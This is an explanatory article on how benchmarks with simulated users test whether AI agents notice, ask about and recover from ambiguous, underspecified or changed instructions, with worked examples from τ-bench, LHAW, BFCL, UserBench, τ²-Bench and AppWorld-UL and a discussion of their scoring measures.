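# Testing how AI agents recover from ambiguous instructions with simulated users

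## Agents, simulated users and the meaning of recovery

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, which are functions that read or change an environment such as a shop's database or a folder of code. People give agents tasks in ordinary language, which leaves things out. To measure how agents cope, researchers build benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in which a second program, the simulated user, plays the person who gave the task. The simulated user is usually another language model. It answers the agent's questions, and in some tests it interrupts with a change of plan. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with every message, tool call and result in order.

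Suppose a customer writes to a shop's agent, "return the shirt I bought last week". The agent opens the customer's account and finds two shirts from last week, one blue and one white. It can ask which one the customer means or guess. Recovery means reaching the result the user intended despite a flawed instruction like this one, or after acting on a wrong reading of it.

### What can be wrong with an instruction

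With two shirts on the account, the request is ambiguous in the strict sense because it has several valid readings, each leading to a different action. An underspecified instruction lacks information that the task needs. Here, the customer has not said whether the refund should go to a credit card or a gift card. The two faults overlap, since a missing colour is also a missing fact, and people often use "ambiguous" for both. They differ in where the agent can discover the problem. The account shows the second shirt but not the customer's refund preference. The agent learns that it needs this preference from the shop's rules, or from a return tool that will not run without a payment method.

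If the account shows that the customer bought no shirt last week, or has already returned the one they bought, the instruction rests on a false premise. Asking "which shirt?" won't help, so the agent has to report what the account shows and let the customer rethink the request.

A customer can also give a clear instruction and then change it. For example, they might ask to return a blue shirt, then decide two minutes later to exchange it for a larger one. Asking a question at the start would not have helped, because the customer had not yet changed their mind. It is therefore useful to distinguish a clarification, which is information the user gives because the agent asked, from a correction, which the user gives unasked after the agent has begun.

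Wording alone rarely determines whether an instruction is defective. If the account held only one shirt, the same seven-word instruction would be complete, and an agent that asked "which shirt?" before opening the account would waste the customer's time.

### The steps of recovery

An agent can fail at several points. It first has to notice that information is missing. An agent whose search returns both shirts may take the one at the top of the list and carry on as though it were the only result. Next, the agent needs to get the missing information, either by asking or because the customer steps in to provide it. The agent must also understand the answer, which is harder than it sounds. If the customer says "the one for my brother", only the customer knows which shirt that is.

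If the agent has already acted on the wrong reading, it has to undo that work, for example by cancelling the return of the white shirt, and then finish the task. An agent that cancels the wrong return, apologises and ends the conversation without returning the right item has only partially recovered. A partial recovery repairs some of the misunderstanding but leaves work undone, harm in place or avoidable costs.

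An agent can get the customer the right shirt either by asking before it acts or by repairing a mistake afterwards, but the two approaches require different abilities and have different drawbacks. An agent that asks first never needs to undo anything, but it takes a little of the customer's time on every order, even when a guess would have been right. An agent that acts first saves that time when it guesses correctly. When it guesses wrong, its recovery depends on whether the environment allows the action to be reversed. It can easily rewrite a draft email, for example, but may not be able to recall a parcel that is already with the courier.

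Designers of telephone systems faced the same trade-off two decades ago. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes a flight-booking system that can check a destination explicitly, by asking whether New York is correct, or implicitly, by asking on what date the caller wants to go to New York. Implicit checks shorten calls, but if the system misheard the city, the misunderstanding can be hard and slow to correct. One compromise was to check implicitly when the speech recogniser's confidence was high, check explicitly when it was low, and ask for the city again when it was very low.

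### Repair in human conversation

By then, sociologists had been studying how people recover from trouble in conversation for decades. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) used tapes of natural talk in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*. They chose the word "repair" over "correction" because speakers often stop to fix something when there is no audible error, such as when they search for a name, and because the fix need not replace anything. They called whatever the repair deals with the "trouble source".

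Schegloff and colleagues also distinguished between the person who starts a repair and the person who completes it. A listener can start one by saying "Huh?", asking a question such as "who?" or "where?", repeating part of what the speaker said, or checking an interpretation, as in "You mean...?". An agent's questions take much the same forms. If it asks "Which shirt?", the customer has to describe the shirt, while "You mean the blue one?" needs only a yes if the guess is right. Both questions add turns to the conversation. Schegloff and colleagues found that speakers who notice a problem in their own speech usually fix it within the same turn, whereas most repairs started by a listener take several turns.

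*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) offers an explanation for why a customer might write "the shirt" without saying which one. Grounding is the paper's term for the process by which two people reach the shared belief that the listener has understood, to a standard "sufficient for current purposes". Speakers try to minimise the total work that both sides put into this, and a rough description that the listener can query often takes the least work. On this account, the customer's wording is sensible with a partner who asks when necessary, but risky with one that guesses without asking.

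Sometimes neither side notices a misunderstanding until the reply arrives. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, gives the example of a press officer at a civil defence headquarters who asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. When he starts pointing them out, she realises he is talking about shelters and tells him she meant the roads. This is called third position repair because the misunderstood turn comes first, the reply that exposes the misunderstanding second, and the fix third. Schegloff regards it as the last systematic opportunity in conversation to catch such a misunderstanding.

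An agent's wording determines whether its user gets that opportunity. "I have started the return of your white shirt" lets the customer see the mistake, while "Your return is on its way" hides it. An agent's mistake can also do more harm than the engineer's wrong answer, which wasted a few seconds of conversation, because the agent may already have changed the database by the time the customer reads its reply.

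### Why use a simulated user

Testing how agents recover requires someone to play the user, and people are slow and expensive. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had participants talk to a shopping agent and expected four tasks to take each person 35 to 40 minutes. In *τ-bench*, a set of customer-service tasks from the company Sierra, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) put the cost of using a language model as the customer at about $0.23 per task, compared with $0.38 for the agent.

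Besides reducing costs, simulated users give researchers more control over the test. Every agent can face the same customer, with the same goal and starting database, and researchers can change one component while keeping the others fixed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent and scoring rule fixed but replaced the simulated user with people, and found that the simulated customers were more cooperative than the real ones. Designers can also control what the user knows. For example, a knowledge-bounded user can reveal only facts from a fixed list, and each only when the agent asks for it.

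Simulated users are older than today's language models. In the 1990s researchers began to build dialogue systems that learned by trial and error, but there were far too few recordings of real calls to learn from. Schatzmann and colleagues mention one system with around 10^87 possible dialogue states, at a time when a typical collection held about a thousand annotated dialogues. A simulated caller could supply as many more dialogues as the system needed. Some early simulators followed fixed, hand-written rules, which could not reproduce the variety of real callers. A 1997 model by Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini instead chose each user action by probability, given only the system's previous action, so the simulated caller had no lasting goal and might ask to fly from New York to New York. Scheffler and Young then gave the caller a goal that stayed fixed for the whole dialogue, with rules for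 the choices that depended on it and probabilities for the rest, but someone had to map out the possible paths in advance. The best-known rule-based design, the agenda-based simulator of 2007, managed the user's goal with a stack and handcrafted rules. According to *MUSE* (2026), such rules gave designers control but took a lot of labour to write and were hard to extend to new subjects. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes rule-based simulators as stable, reproducible and cheap, but too narrow in their range of language.

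Language models removed most of the hand-coding. The goal that Scheffler and Young stored as a table can now be a paragraph of English, and the model generates the simulated user's wording from it.

### One τ-bench episode

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each, the simulated user receives a hidden instruction that describes who the customer is and what they want. The agent never sees it. The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools, and has to learn everything else from the customer's messages and the database. The simulated user, for its part, reads the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

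In one episode that Yao and colleagues print in full, a customer named Yusuf Rossi has received an order and wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The agent has to establish who he is, read the order and look up which variants the shop has. Those calls only read the database, but the exchange tool writes to it. Before any such change, the policy requires the agent to list the details and get the customer's explicit agreement. The policy also allows only one exchange or return per delivered order, so the agent has to collect every item before it calls the exchange tool.

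The agent submitted one exchange early, without the second. This blocked the second exchange, and the agent could not reverse the first. After that, no question could have rescued the task, however well the agent understood what Rossi wanted. Recovery depends on the environment's rules as well as on the agent. In this shop, the agent could only have avoided the problem by asking whether Rossi wanted anything else before it submitted the first exchange.

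The conversation ends when the simulated user produces a stop marker. A program then compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and uses text matching to check that the agent told the customer what the task required. The attempt scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. Rossi's order could not match because it had one exchange on record instead of two.

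The same check would work for the two shirts. τ-bench's shop gives every combination of colour and size its own item number, so returning the white shirt and returning the blue one leave different databases. The program can distinguish them without using the conversation, but its result therefore does not show whether the agent asked. τ-bench also differs from a test of true ambiguity because each hidden instruction leads to a single correct outcome. Only the agent lacks information, and only until the customer mentions it.

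Later benchmarks built on this layout. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench as letting the user call tools too, as a customer does when technical support asks them to change a setting on their own phone. *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs a simulated customer with a tool-calling agent for tasks that span several service domains, and runs without human involvement.

### pass@k and pass^k

A simulated user words its messages differently from run to run, and the agent's behaviour varies as well, so a single success is weak evidence. Researchers therefore repeat each task. Two measures summarise the repeats. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are:

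pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The fraction in the formula for pass^k is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, both measures give 75% for k = 1. For k = 4, pass@k is 100%, because with only two failures any four attempts must include a success, while pass^k is 15/70, or about 21%.

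The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether someone can pick from several attempts. pass@k suits a programmer who can run four attempts against a test suite and keep the one that works. pass^k suits a shop that serves thousands of customers, because each customer gets one attempt and nearly all the attempts need to go right. An agent can also get a high pass@k by luck. One that chooses at random between the blue shirt and the white one has a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%. When τ-bench appeared in June 2024, GPT-4o, a leading model then but long since superseded, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

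## Removing information from a task and checking that it matters

Yao and colleagues wrote τ-bench's tasks with the facts already split between the customer and the agent. It takes less work to build this kind of test from a task that agents can already do, by deleting a detail from the instruction and giving that detail to a simulated user. But it's hard to tell from the wording alone what effect the deletion will have.

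Suppose an instruction asks an agent to format a spreadsheet with the header row in "skyblue (#87CEEB)". Deleting only the code barely changes the task, because #87CEEB is the standard web code for sky blue. If the colour name is deleted too, the agent has to pick a colour and will almost certainly pick a wrong one. A deletion can also leave a complete but different task. If the age range is deleted from a request for all users aged 18 to 34, an agent that returns every user has followed the instruction. A grader that still expects the shorter list would fail that agent, although the agent had no reason to ask for clarification.

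In *LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a pipeline that automatically deletes details from a task's instructions, then runs agents on the shortened instructions to see what each deletion did. The company Scale AI released the pipeline in February 2026.

### Choosing what to delete

The tasks come from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests how agents use tools on many different servers, TheAgentCompany puts the agent to work in a simulated software company, and SWE-Bench Pro has it repair code in response to real GitHub issues. Pu and colleagues wanted tasks that agents could do with the full instruction, since otherwise a failure after the deletion might only mean that the task was hard. For SWE-Bench Pro and MCP-Atlas, they required every reference model to solve a task at least once in three attempts. TheAgentCompany was too difficult for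 that rule, because the leading models had solved only 7 of the 33 candidate tasks. They instead accepted 13 tasks on which agents reached, on average, at least half of the checkpoints (sub-goals that the benchmark scores separately).

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then picks out segments in each instruction, which are short pieces of text that carry one fact each. It sorts them into four kinds. Goal segments describe what to produce, such as the name and format of a report. Constraint segments cover how to do it, such as "top 5" or a rounding rule. Input segments specify where the data is. Context segments give background knowledge, such as the meaning of an acronym or the firm's rule for overtime pay.

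The model also gives each segment two scores, each of which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality estimates how badly the task would fail if the agent used a wrong value. Guessability estimates how easily the agent could work out the right value without being told. Together they rank the segments:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a wrong name makes the task fail and the agent cannot discover the right one. An input file may matter just as much, but an agent can often find it by listing the folder, so it scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A value that any agent would choose by default scores 0.

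The pipeline can then delete a segment or make it vaguer. In the spreadsheet task, the vaguer versions replace the colour with "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color". Every variant in the released benchmark was made by deleting one or two segments.

### Sorting the variants by trial

The priority score is only a model's prediction, so Pu and colleagues checked it by running an agent several times on each candidate, usually three. They recorded the terminal state of each attempt, meaning the list of checkpoints it passed and failed. If c is the number of successful attempts, the written definitions are:

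- **Outcome-critical:** c = 0.
- **Divergent:** c > 0, with more than one terminal state.
- **Benign:** c > 0, with a single terminal state. The agent therefore succeeded every time.
- **New task:** c = 0, with a single terminal state.

Suppose the spreadsheet task has three checkpoints, for the new sheet, the header colour and the centring of the cells. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, some invented results might look like this:

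| Deleted from the instruction | Three attempts | Successes | Terminal states | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code, leaving "skyblue" | 111, 111, 111 | 3 | 1 | Benign |
| "Horizontally", leaving "centered" | 111, 110, 111 | 2 | 2 | Divergent |
| The colour and the centring | 100, 101, 100 | 0 | 2 | Outcome-critical |
| The colour, both word and code | 101, 101, 101 | 0 | 1 | Outcome-critical or new task |

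The last row fits two definitions, because every new task also has c = 0. The documentation in Scale AI's *LHAW* code repository narrows "outcome-critical" to variants whose failed attempts end in different states. That removes the overlap but leaves no class for variants where the missing fact makes every attempt fail in the same way.

A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the shortened instruction and the agent's final response from every attempt. It checks whether all the attempts reached the same answer and whether that answer completes the task as now worded. If both are true, the variant is a new task and the pipeline discards it.

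The terminal states could not settle this without the judge, because an agent that picks yellow, then grey, then pale green gets 101 each time, just as it would if it picked yellow three times. The judge should keep the variant when the answers differ. When the agent picks yellow every time, the judge might throw the variant out, although its instructions tell it to count unstated assumptions against the agent. So whether a gap counts as outcome-critical can depend on whether agents happen to share a habit.

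With only three attempts, a variant can also wrongly appear impossible to solve without help. An agent with a 20% chance of guessing correctly will fail all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

Deleting information from the 13 TheAgentCompany tasks produced 233 candidates: 146 outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. Using vague wording instead raised the outcome-critical count to 173 and lowered pass@3 from about 30% to 19%. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to guess confidently, whereas a missing detail may prompt them to ask. Asking is a doubtful explanation for these figures, because the simulated user joins the pipeline only at a later stage, so an agent that noticed the gap apparently had nobody to ask.

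*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) found the opposite. It includes seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. Five models attempted the tasks under four harnesses, the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tool calls. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with the complete version. Success was lower when information was missing than when it was ambiguous: 12.5% against 25.0% for goals, 19.4% against 27.8% for context, and 0% against 33.7% for constraints.

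The zero partly explains the disagreement. When the instruction left out a restriction, agents still finished the work in 77.5% of runs, as often as with the complete instruction, but every finished run broke the restriction. Huang and colleagues grade against the intended task whether or not the agent could have known about it. LHAW's judge would probably have discarded many of these variants as new tasks. Huang and colleagues also edited tool descriptions and the data that tools return, so agents had fewer places to find a missing fact.

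### What agents recovered by asking

The finished LHAW benchmark has 285 variants: 100 from MCP-Atlas, 85 from TheAgentCompany and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro. Of these, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Benign variants help catch agents that ask unnecessary questions. Scale AI labels benign variants "proceed" and outcome-critical ones "clarify". It also labels divergent variants "proceed", which is harder to defend, since asking a question might have made the failed attempts succeed.

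Agents attempted the variants with and without a tool called ask_user. The tool passes the agent's question to a second model, by default GPT-4.1. This model has the original instruction and the deleted details, and is supposed to reveal only those details. The agent's prompt includes a warning that the task may lack critical information and an instruction to use the tool for anything missing, so the scores show how agents behave after a strong hint.

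The table gives pass@3 for four of the five models that Pu and colleagues tested. These models were leading at the time, but newer ones had replaced them by December 2026.

| Benchmark | Agent | Full instruction | Detail deleted | Deleted, with user | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
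| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% | 48% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 29% | 35% | 79% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

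MCP-Atlas gives the cleanest comparison because each variant comes from a different task. On the other two benchmarks, several variants can share a task, so GPT-5.2's 91% on SWE-Bench Pro doesn't mean the model did better with a detail missing than with the full instruction.

Deleting information from MCP-Atlas tasks lowered Opus 4.5's score by 53 points, and asking questions recovered 31 of them. Nearly all of the recovery came from the 50 outcome-critical variants, where its pass@3 rose from 14% to 70%. Without help, it solved 92% of the variants that lacked context, compared with roughly 40% for each of the other kinds of missing information, but only about a dozen variants lacked context.

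The gains on TheAgentCompany are small enough to be chance. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash never used the ask_user tool it was given, yet its pass@3 rose by 9 points on the divergent variants and fell by 8 on the benign ones, which shows how much scores can drift between runs. The agents had also struggled with TheAgentCompany's tasks when given full instructions, so an answer from the user often left other obstacles in place. Prompting the agent to plan or review its work didn't help either. GPT-5.2 with a user scored between 17.5% and 18.4% on the outcome-critical variants across four prompting styles.

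On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and gained 22 points, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing. Asking may not explain the whole difference, because Sonnet had less to gain. It solved 45% of the supposedly outcome-critical variants without a user, presumably by working out the missing detail from the code.

GPT-5.2's scores are also odd. Without a user, it solved 0% of the outcome-critical variants, 100% of the divergent ones and 100% of the benign ones. The definitions would produce this pattern if the variants had been classified by GPT-5.2's own attempts. In that case, it had already failed each of the 31 outcome-critical variants three times, and some of its later successes would have come from trying again, with or without an answer from the user.

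Pu and colleagues also had a judge model look for faults in the MCP-Atlas attempts in which the agent asked a question. For GPT-5.2, the judge flagged poor question quality in 97% of these attempts, mostly because the agent had bundled several questions into one. The rate was nearly the same among failed attempts, at 98%, so bundling doesn't seem to have done much harm. Asking about the wrong thing was more closely linked to failure. The judge found it in 47% of GPT-5.2's attempts with a question and 60% of the failed ones.

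### The price of a question

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas, but Sonnet asked 186 questions over 300 attempts and GPT-5.2 asked nearly 500. To compare agents on this, Pu and colleagues divide the improvement by the number of questions:

gain per question = change in pass@3 ÷ total questions asked

Sonnet recovered 32 points over 186 questions, or about 0.17 points per question, and GPT-5.2 recovered 0.07 per question. With 100 variants, one point is one variant, so Sonnet recovered about one variant for every six questions and GPT-5.2 about one for every fifteen.

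Gain per question can only be compared within one benchmark. If a benchmark had twice as many variants, agents would ask about twice as many questions for the same change in percentage, and gain per question would halve. The measure can also make an agent that rarely asks look better than it is. The highest figure in LHAW, 0.24, is for Gemini 3 Pro on TheAgentCompany, where it asked in 18% of attempts and gained 4.8 points, or about four variants out of 85.

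Whether fifteen questions are too many depends on how busy the user is. To test whether agents take this into account, Pu and colleagues added one of three notes to Sonnet 4.5's prompt on MCP-Atlas. The notes described the user as a supervisor waiting in a live session to answer, a standard user who was doing other work but available, or a busy executive whom the agent should not disturb. The results below use the checkpoint score, which is the share of sub-goals achieved. Without a user, the score was 39.3%.

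| Note in the agent's prompt | Questions | Gain in checkpoint score | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points | 0.09 |
| Standard user | 241 | 23.8 points | 0.10 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points | 0.13 |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points | 0.13 |

The extra questions brought diminishing returns. Sonnet asked 62 more questions with no note than with the busy executive, and scored 6.6 points higher. With the supervisor, it asked another 80 and gained only 2.3 points. Sonnet also cut back roughly where questions mattered least. It averaged 0.99 questions per attempt on outcome-critical variants with the supervisor, and 0.22 on benign variants with the executive.

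It is less clear that Sonnet was weighing the user's time. The supervisor note also told it not to guess, and the executive note told it to interrupt only if continuing would cause a factual failure and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. An agent that just followed those instructions would produce much the same results. A cleaner test would describe only how busy the user is and let the agent decide how to act.

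### Deleted details and real omissions

LHAW changes only the instruction, so the missing fact may still be somewhere in the environment. An agent that lists a folder and finds one attendance file has recovered without asking, as a sensible colleague would. Pu and colleagues rely on the repeated trials to show that such cases are benign. Searching still takes extra work, though. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues found that agents with ambiguous or missing context used about 67,000 more tokens per run (an increase of more than 60%) than agents with the complete version, and still succeeded far less often.

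An agent that lacks a detail can also fail for some other reason. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reran 84 of LHAW's variants in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. On the MCP-Atlas variants with a deleted constraint, pass@3 was 12% whether or not agents had the full instruction. To guard against this, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) also require in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that at least one model pass nearly 90% of the time once it has all the answers.

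Automatic deletion can also produce unnatural instructions that reveal a word is missing. One shortened version of the spreadsheet task tells the agent to "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". A human check can catch such problems. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a test of agents that research questions and write up answers, two authors read every generated query. They rewrote 6% to sound more natural and revised another 8% because the technical terms were not properly obscured.

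A bigger worry is that people leave out different information from what these tests delete, and more of it. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 718 opening requests that developers had sent to coding agents with the problem descriptions in two standard coding benchmarks, one of them SWE-Bench Pro. Of the developers' requests, 88% contained little or nothing beyond a statement of the problem, compared with only 7% of the benchmark descriptions. Deleting one or two segments from a full description therefore still leaves the agent with far more information than most developers would have given it.

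Much of what developers omit makes little difference. Kim and colleagues removed one type of information at a time from bug reports and ran four models on the results. Removing the reproduction steps, the details of the software environment and other background lowered the success rate by less than 2 points in total, while removing the description of what the program should have done lowered it by 8. Across seven models, requests that matched the developers' habits lowered the success rate by 6.4 points on average. Agents took slightly more steps on these requests, but the extra exploration didn't make up for the loss. None of the seven was among the strongest coding models of August 2026, so the best agents may fill such gaps more easily.

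Some real instructions lack information because the user never had the right idea of the problem. In a study in *BASIS* (2026), annotators read real coding sessions and found 47 where the developer's instruction was incomplete or incorrect. The agent followed the instruction literally in about 47% of them, asked a question but stayed within the developer's mistaken view of the problem in another 34%, and recognised the gap and acted on it in only 19%. LHAW can't reproduce this situation because its simulated user always has a complete and correct instruction to consult, whereas a developer with the wrong idea of the bug can answer every question the agent asks and still mislead it.

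## What the simulated user knows and is allowed to say

Benchmarks differ in what the simulated user knows, when it may speak and whether it can do anything besides talk. These choices affect which failures a test can detect. They can also cause failures when the simulated user behaves in a way that no agent could handle.

### A user who follows a script

The simplest simulated user is a list of messages. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used test of how well models call tools. Since its third version, BFCL has included conversations in which a program sends the user's messages in a fixed order, whatever the agent replies.

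Some of these conversations leave out a value on purpose. *RODS* (2026) reproduces one in which the user asks for information about AAPL, Apple's ticker symbol, and then for the average of several figures for "a stock". The third message, "The stock should be AAPL," reads like the answer to a question, but the program sends it even if the agent hasn't asked one.

A script gives every agent the same words, so it can show whether an agent combines a late piece of information with an earlier request. It is much worse at testing whether agents ask for missing information. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) read BFCL's scoring code and found that it skips the turn with the missing value. An agent therefore gets no credit for asking and loses nothing by guessing, unless the guess affects a later check. If the agent asks again on the next turn, perhaps to confirm the ticker before placing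 an order, it gets no answer and fails the whole conversation because it made no tool call when the script expected one.

An agent can fail even when it correctly guesses what the user means before being told. In the example, Apple is the only stock the user has mentioned, so an agent might reasonably assume the user means Apple and calculate the average straight away. If it sees no need for another call when the third message arrives, it fails.

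To measure the decision that BFCL skips, Liu and Han found 223 pairs of turns that differed only in whether a value or tool was missing. They checked whether each model attempted an action that would change the environment, which it should do on the complete turn but not on the incomplete one. GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete turns and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. Its average of 80.7% was the highest of seven models, although the top six were within five points. BFCL's scoring ranked GPT-5.4 sixth on the same incomplete conversations, at 32.7%.

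Liu and Han then added an instruction to GPT-5.4's prompt to act without asking. Its BFCL score on conversations with a missing value rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, even though it attempted an action on 22.8% of the incomplete turns, twice as often as before. Developers who tune a model to do well on these conversations may therefore be teaching it to guess.

Agents that ask for permission have the same problem. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) found that 322 of the 734 turns in BFCL's basic conversations call for a destructive action, such as deleting a file or placing an order. An agent that stops to check with the user fails the turn. They added a rule-based user that can answer yes, or answer no and repeat the original request. This recovered up to four points for models that asked questions, but the gains came from clarifying questions, not requests for permission. Of the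 712 conversations that needed a destructive action, no model completed more than six with every such action confirmed.

### A free user with a private brief

The customer in τ-bench can reply to anything the agent says, so its brief can include wishes that depend on what the agent finds. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her the most money, and she wants to know both amounts. A fixed script couldn't handle this well, because her next message depends on the agent's answer. Free replies can also show the effects of bad information because, as Yao and colleagues note, a customer may cancel or exchange an item after the agent quotes the wrong price.

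But the brief has to specify everything that affects the outcome. If it doesn't specify a payment method, the simulated customer may choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and only one choice will produce the expected database. Yao and colleagues revised each brief after trial runs until they found no more ambiguities. Even so, when they read 40 failed attempts by GPT-4o, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in the brief.

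A free customer can also approve a mistake. In one episode, the customer wanted a less bright lamp and accepted the agent's recommendation without checking its features. Yao and colleagues argue that agents should be able to cope with this because real customers do it too. That standard is fair for a shop measuring how often its customers get the right lamp, but less helpful to a researcher studying whether the agent asked the right question. The final score is the same whether the agent misunderstood the customer or the customer wasn't paying attention.

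### A user who drops hints

People don't always state their preferences plainly. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a traveller who starts by giving only the basics of a trip, then reveals preferences one at a time, as hints. A traveller who wants a direct flight might say they have a packed schedule and like to spend as little time as possible in transit. The traveller gives a hint when the agent asks about a relevant topic, or unprompted after several turns without progress.

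The agent must recommend an option for each part of the trip, such as the flight or the hotel. The search results for each part contain one best option, three others that fit every preference, ten that violate at least one, and five irrelevant ones. The best option scores 1, the other suitable ones score 0.8, and the rest score 0. A random pick would average about 0.18, or (1 + 3 × 0.8) / 19.

In July 2025, four of the eleven models scored 0.18 or less when they could recommend only one option for each part. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.33, after learning 24% of the traveller's preferences by asking. When models could recommend several options and keep the highest score, GPT-4o reached 0.71 by covering more of the options, although it learned only 13% of the preferences by asking. All eleven models are now out of date, but the comparison still shows how easily an agent can raise its score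 by guessing when a test accepts several answers.

UserBench can detect an agent that recommends an option before it understands the traveller. But hints make the cause of a wrong recommendation harder to identify, because the agent may have misread a hint or failed to use it. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences in the single-option test, 34% including unprompted hints, yet scored slightly below GPT-4o. The unprompted hints also help agents that ask poor questions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, received 18% of the preferences this way and only 11% by asking. Qian and colleagues report the two figures separately so that agents don't get credit for questions they never asked.

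### A user who can act

In the technical-support tasks of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the simulated user has its own phone, with 15 tools that read the phone's state and 15 that change it. The agent has separate tools for the customer's account.

One customer, John Smith, reports that his phone shows "No Service". Before the conversation starts, a program switches on airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card. The agent asks Smith to check the phone's status, and he finds that airplane mode is on. Turning it off doesn't restore the signal, so the agent asks about the SIM card and has him reinsert it. The attempt succeeds if the phone is connected at the end.

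The phone supplies facts that designers would otherwise have to write into a brief. If the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the user can look. Having the phone seems to make the user more reliable. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated user made errors in 8 of 50 phone-support conversations, compared with 20 of 50 retail conversations, where the user has only a brief. Errors that made the task impossible occurred in three phone-support conversations and six retail ones, which is too few to tell whether the phone helped prevent them.

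This design tests whether an agent can guide someone else through a repair. To separate that skill from diagnosing the fault, Barres and colleagues also gave agents a written description of the problem and direct control of the phone, with no user. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34% of tasks with a user and about 52% without one. For o4-mini, the figures were 42% and about 67%. In another condition, agents received the full list of correct steps but still had to talk the user through them. Both models did better than in the normal test, so diagnosis was also part of the difficulty. Both models date from early 2025, and the size of these gaps may not hold for newer ones.

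A user who can act may also fix the problem without the agent's help. Under its prompt, the simulated user should use a tool only when the agent requests it, and refuse requests for several actions at once. If the simulated user ignores this and reinserts the SIM card on its own, the agent gets credit for a repair it didn't suggest. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) uses only the retail tasks because the user there has no tools and can't complete the task for the agent. The tool-use rule also makes the simulated user unusually obedient. A real caller may have tried several settings before phoning, and may not remember which ones.

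### A user with a fixed list of answers

A knowledge-bounded user answers questions, unlike BFCL's script, but has less room to improvise than τ-bench's customer. *STT-Arena* (2026) prompts its user to reveal withheld details only when the agent asks for them directly, and not to invent facts. *RealCLI* (2026), a test of agents that work through a command line, has stricter rules. Its user knows only what is in the script, and can't describe parts of the environment it can't see or approve a technical choice the script doesn't cover. The user also keeps a log, which a program uses to check that the user followed the script.

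Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, turn this idea into a general method for building tasks. They started with AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. They represent a task as four parts:

T = (I, S₀, E, K)

I is the instruction, and S₀ is the initial state, meaning the contents of the apps when the agent starts. E is the evaluation, a set of tests that check the apps afterwards. K is what only the user knows, written as question–answer pairs:

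K = {(q₁, a₁), (q₂, a₂), …, (qₙ, aₙ)}

In an ordinary AppWorld task, K is empty because the agent can find everything it needs in the instruction and the apps. Chen and colleagues change the instruction, the apps or the tests to create a gap, and put the information that fills it in K. They create three kinds of situation:

| Situation | Request | What the agent should discover | User's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
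| Underspecified | Attach my workout note to the email for Chad and send it | There are two workout notes, one with a plan and one about motivation | Attach the one about motivation |
| Infeasible | Forward the announcement to this email address | The address doesn't exist | Here is the correct address |
| Needs approval | Order what my brother asked for, but check with me if the money he sent doesn't match the total price | The amounts don't match | He forgot to mention a shredder, so order that too |

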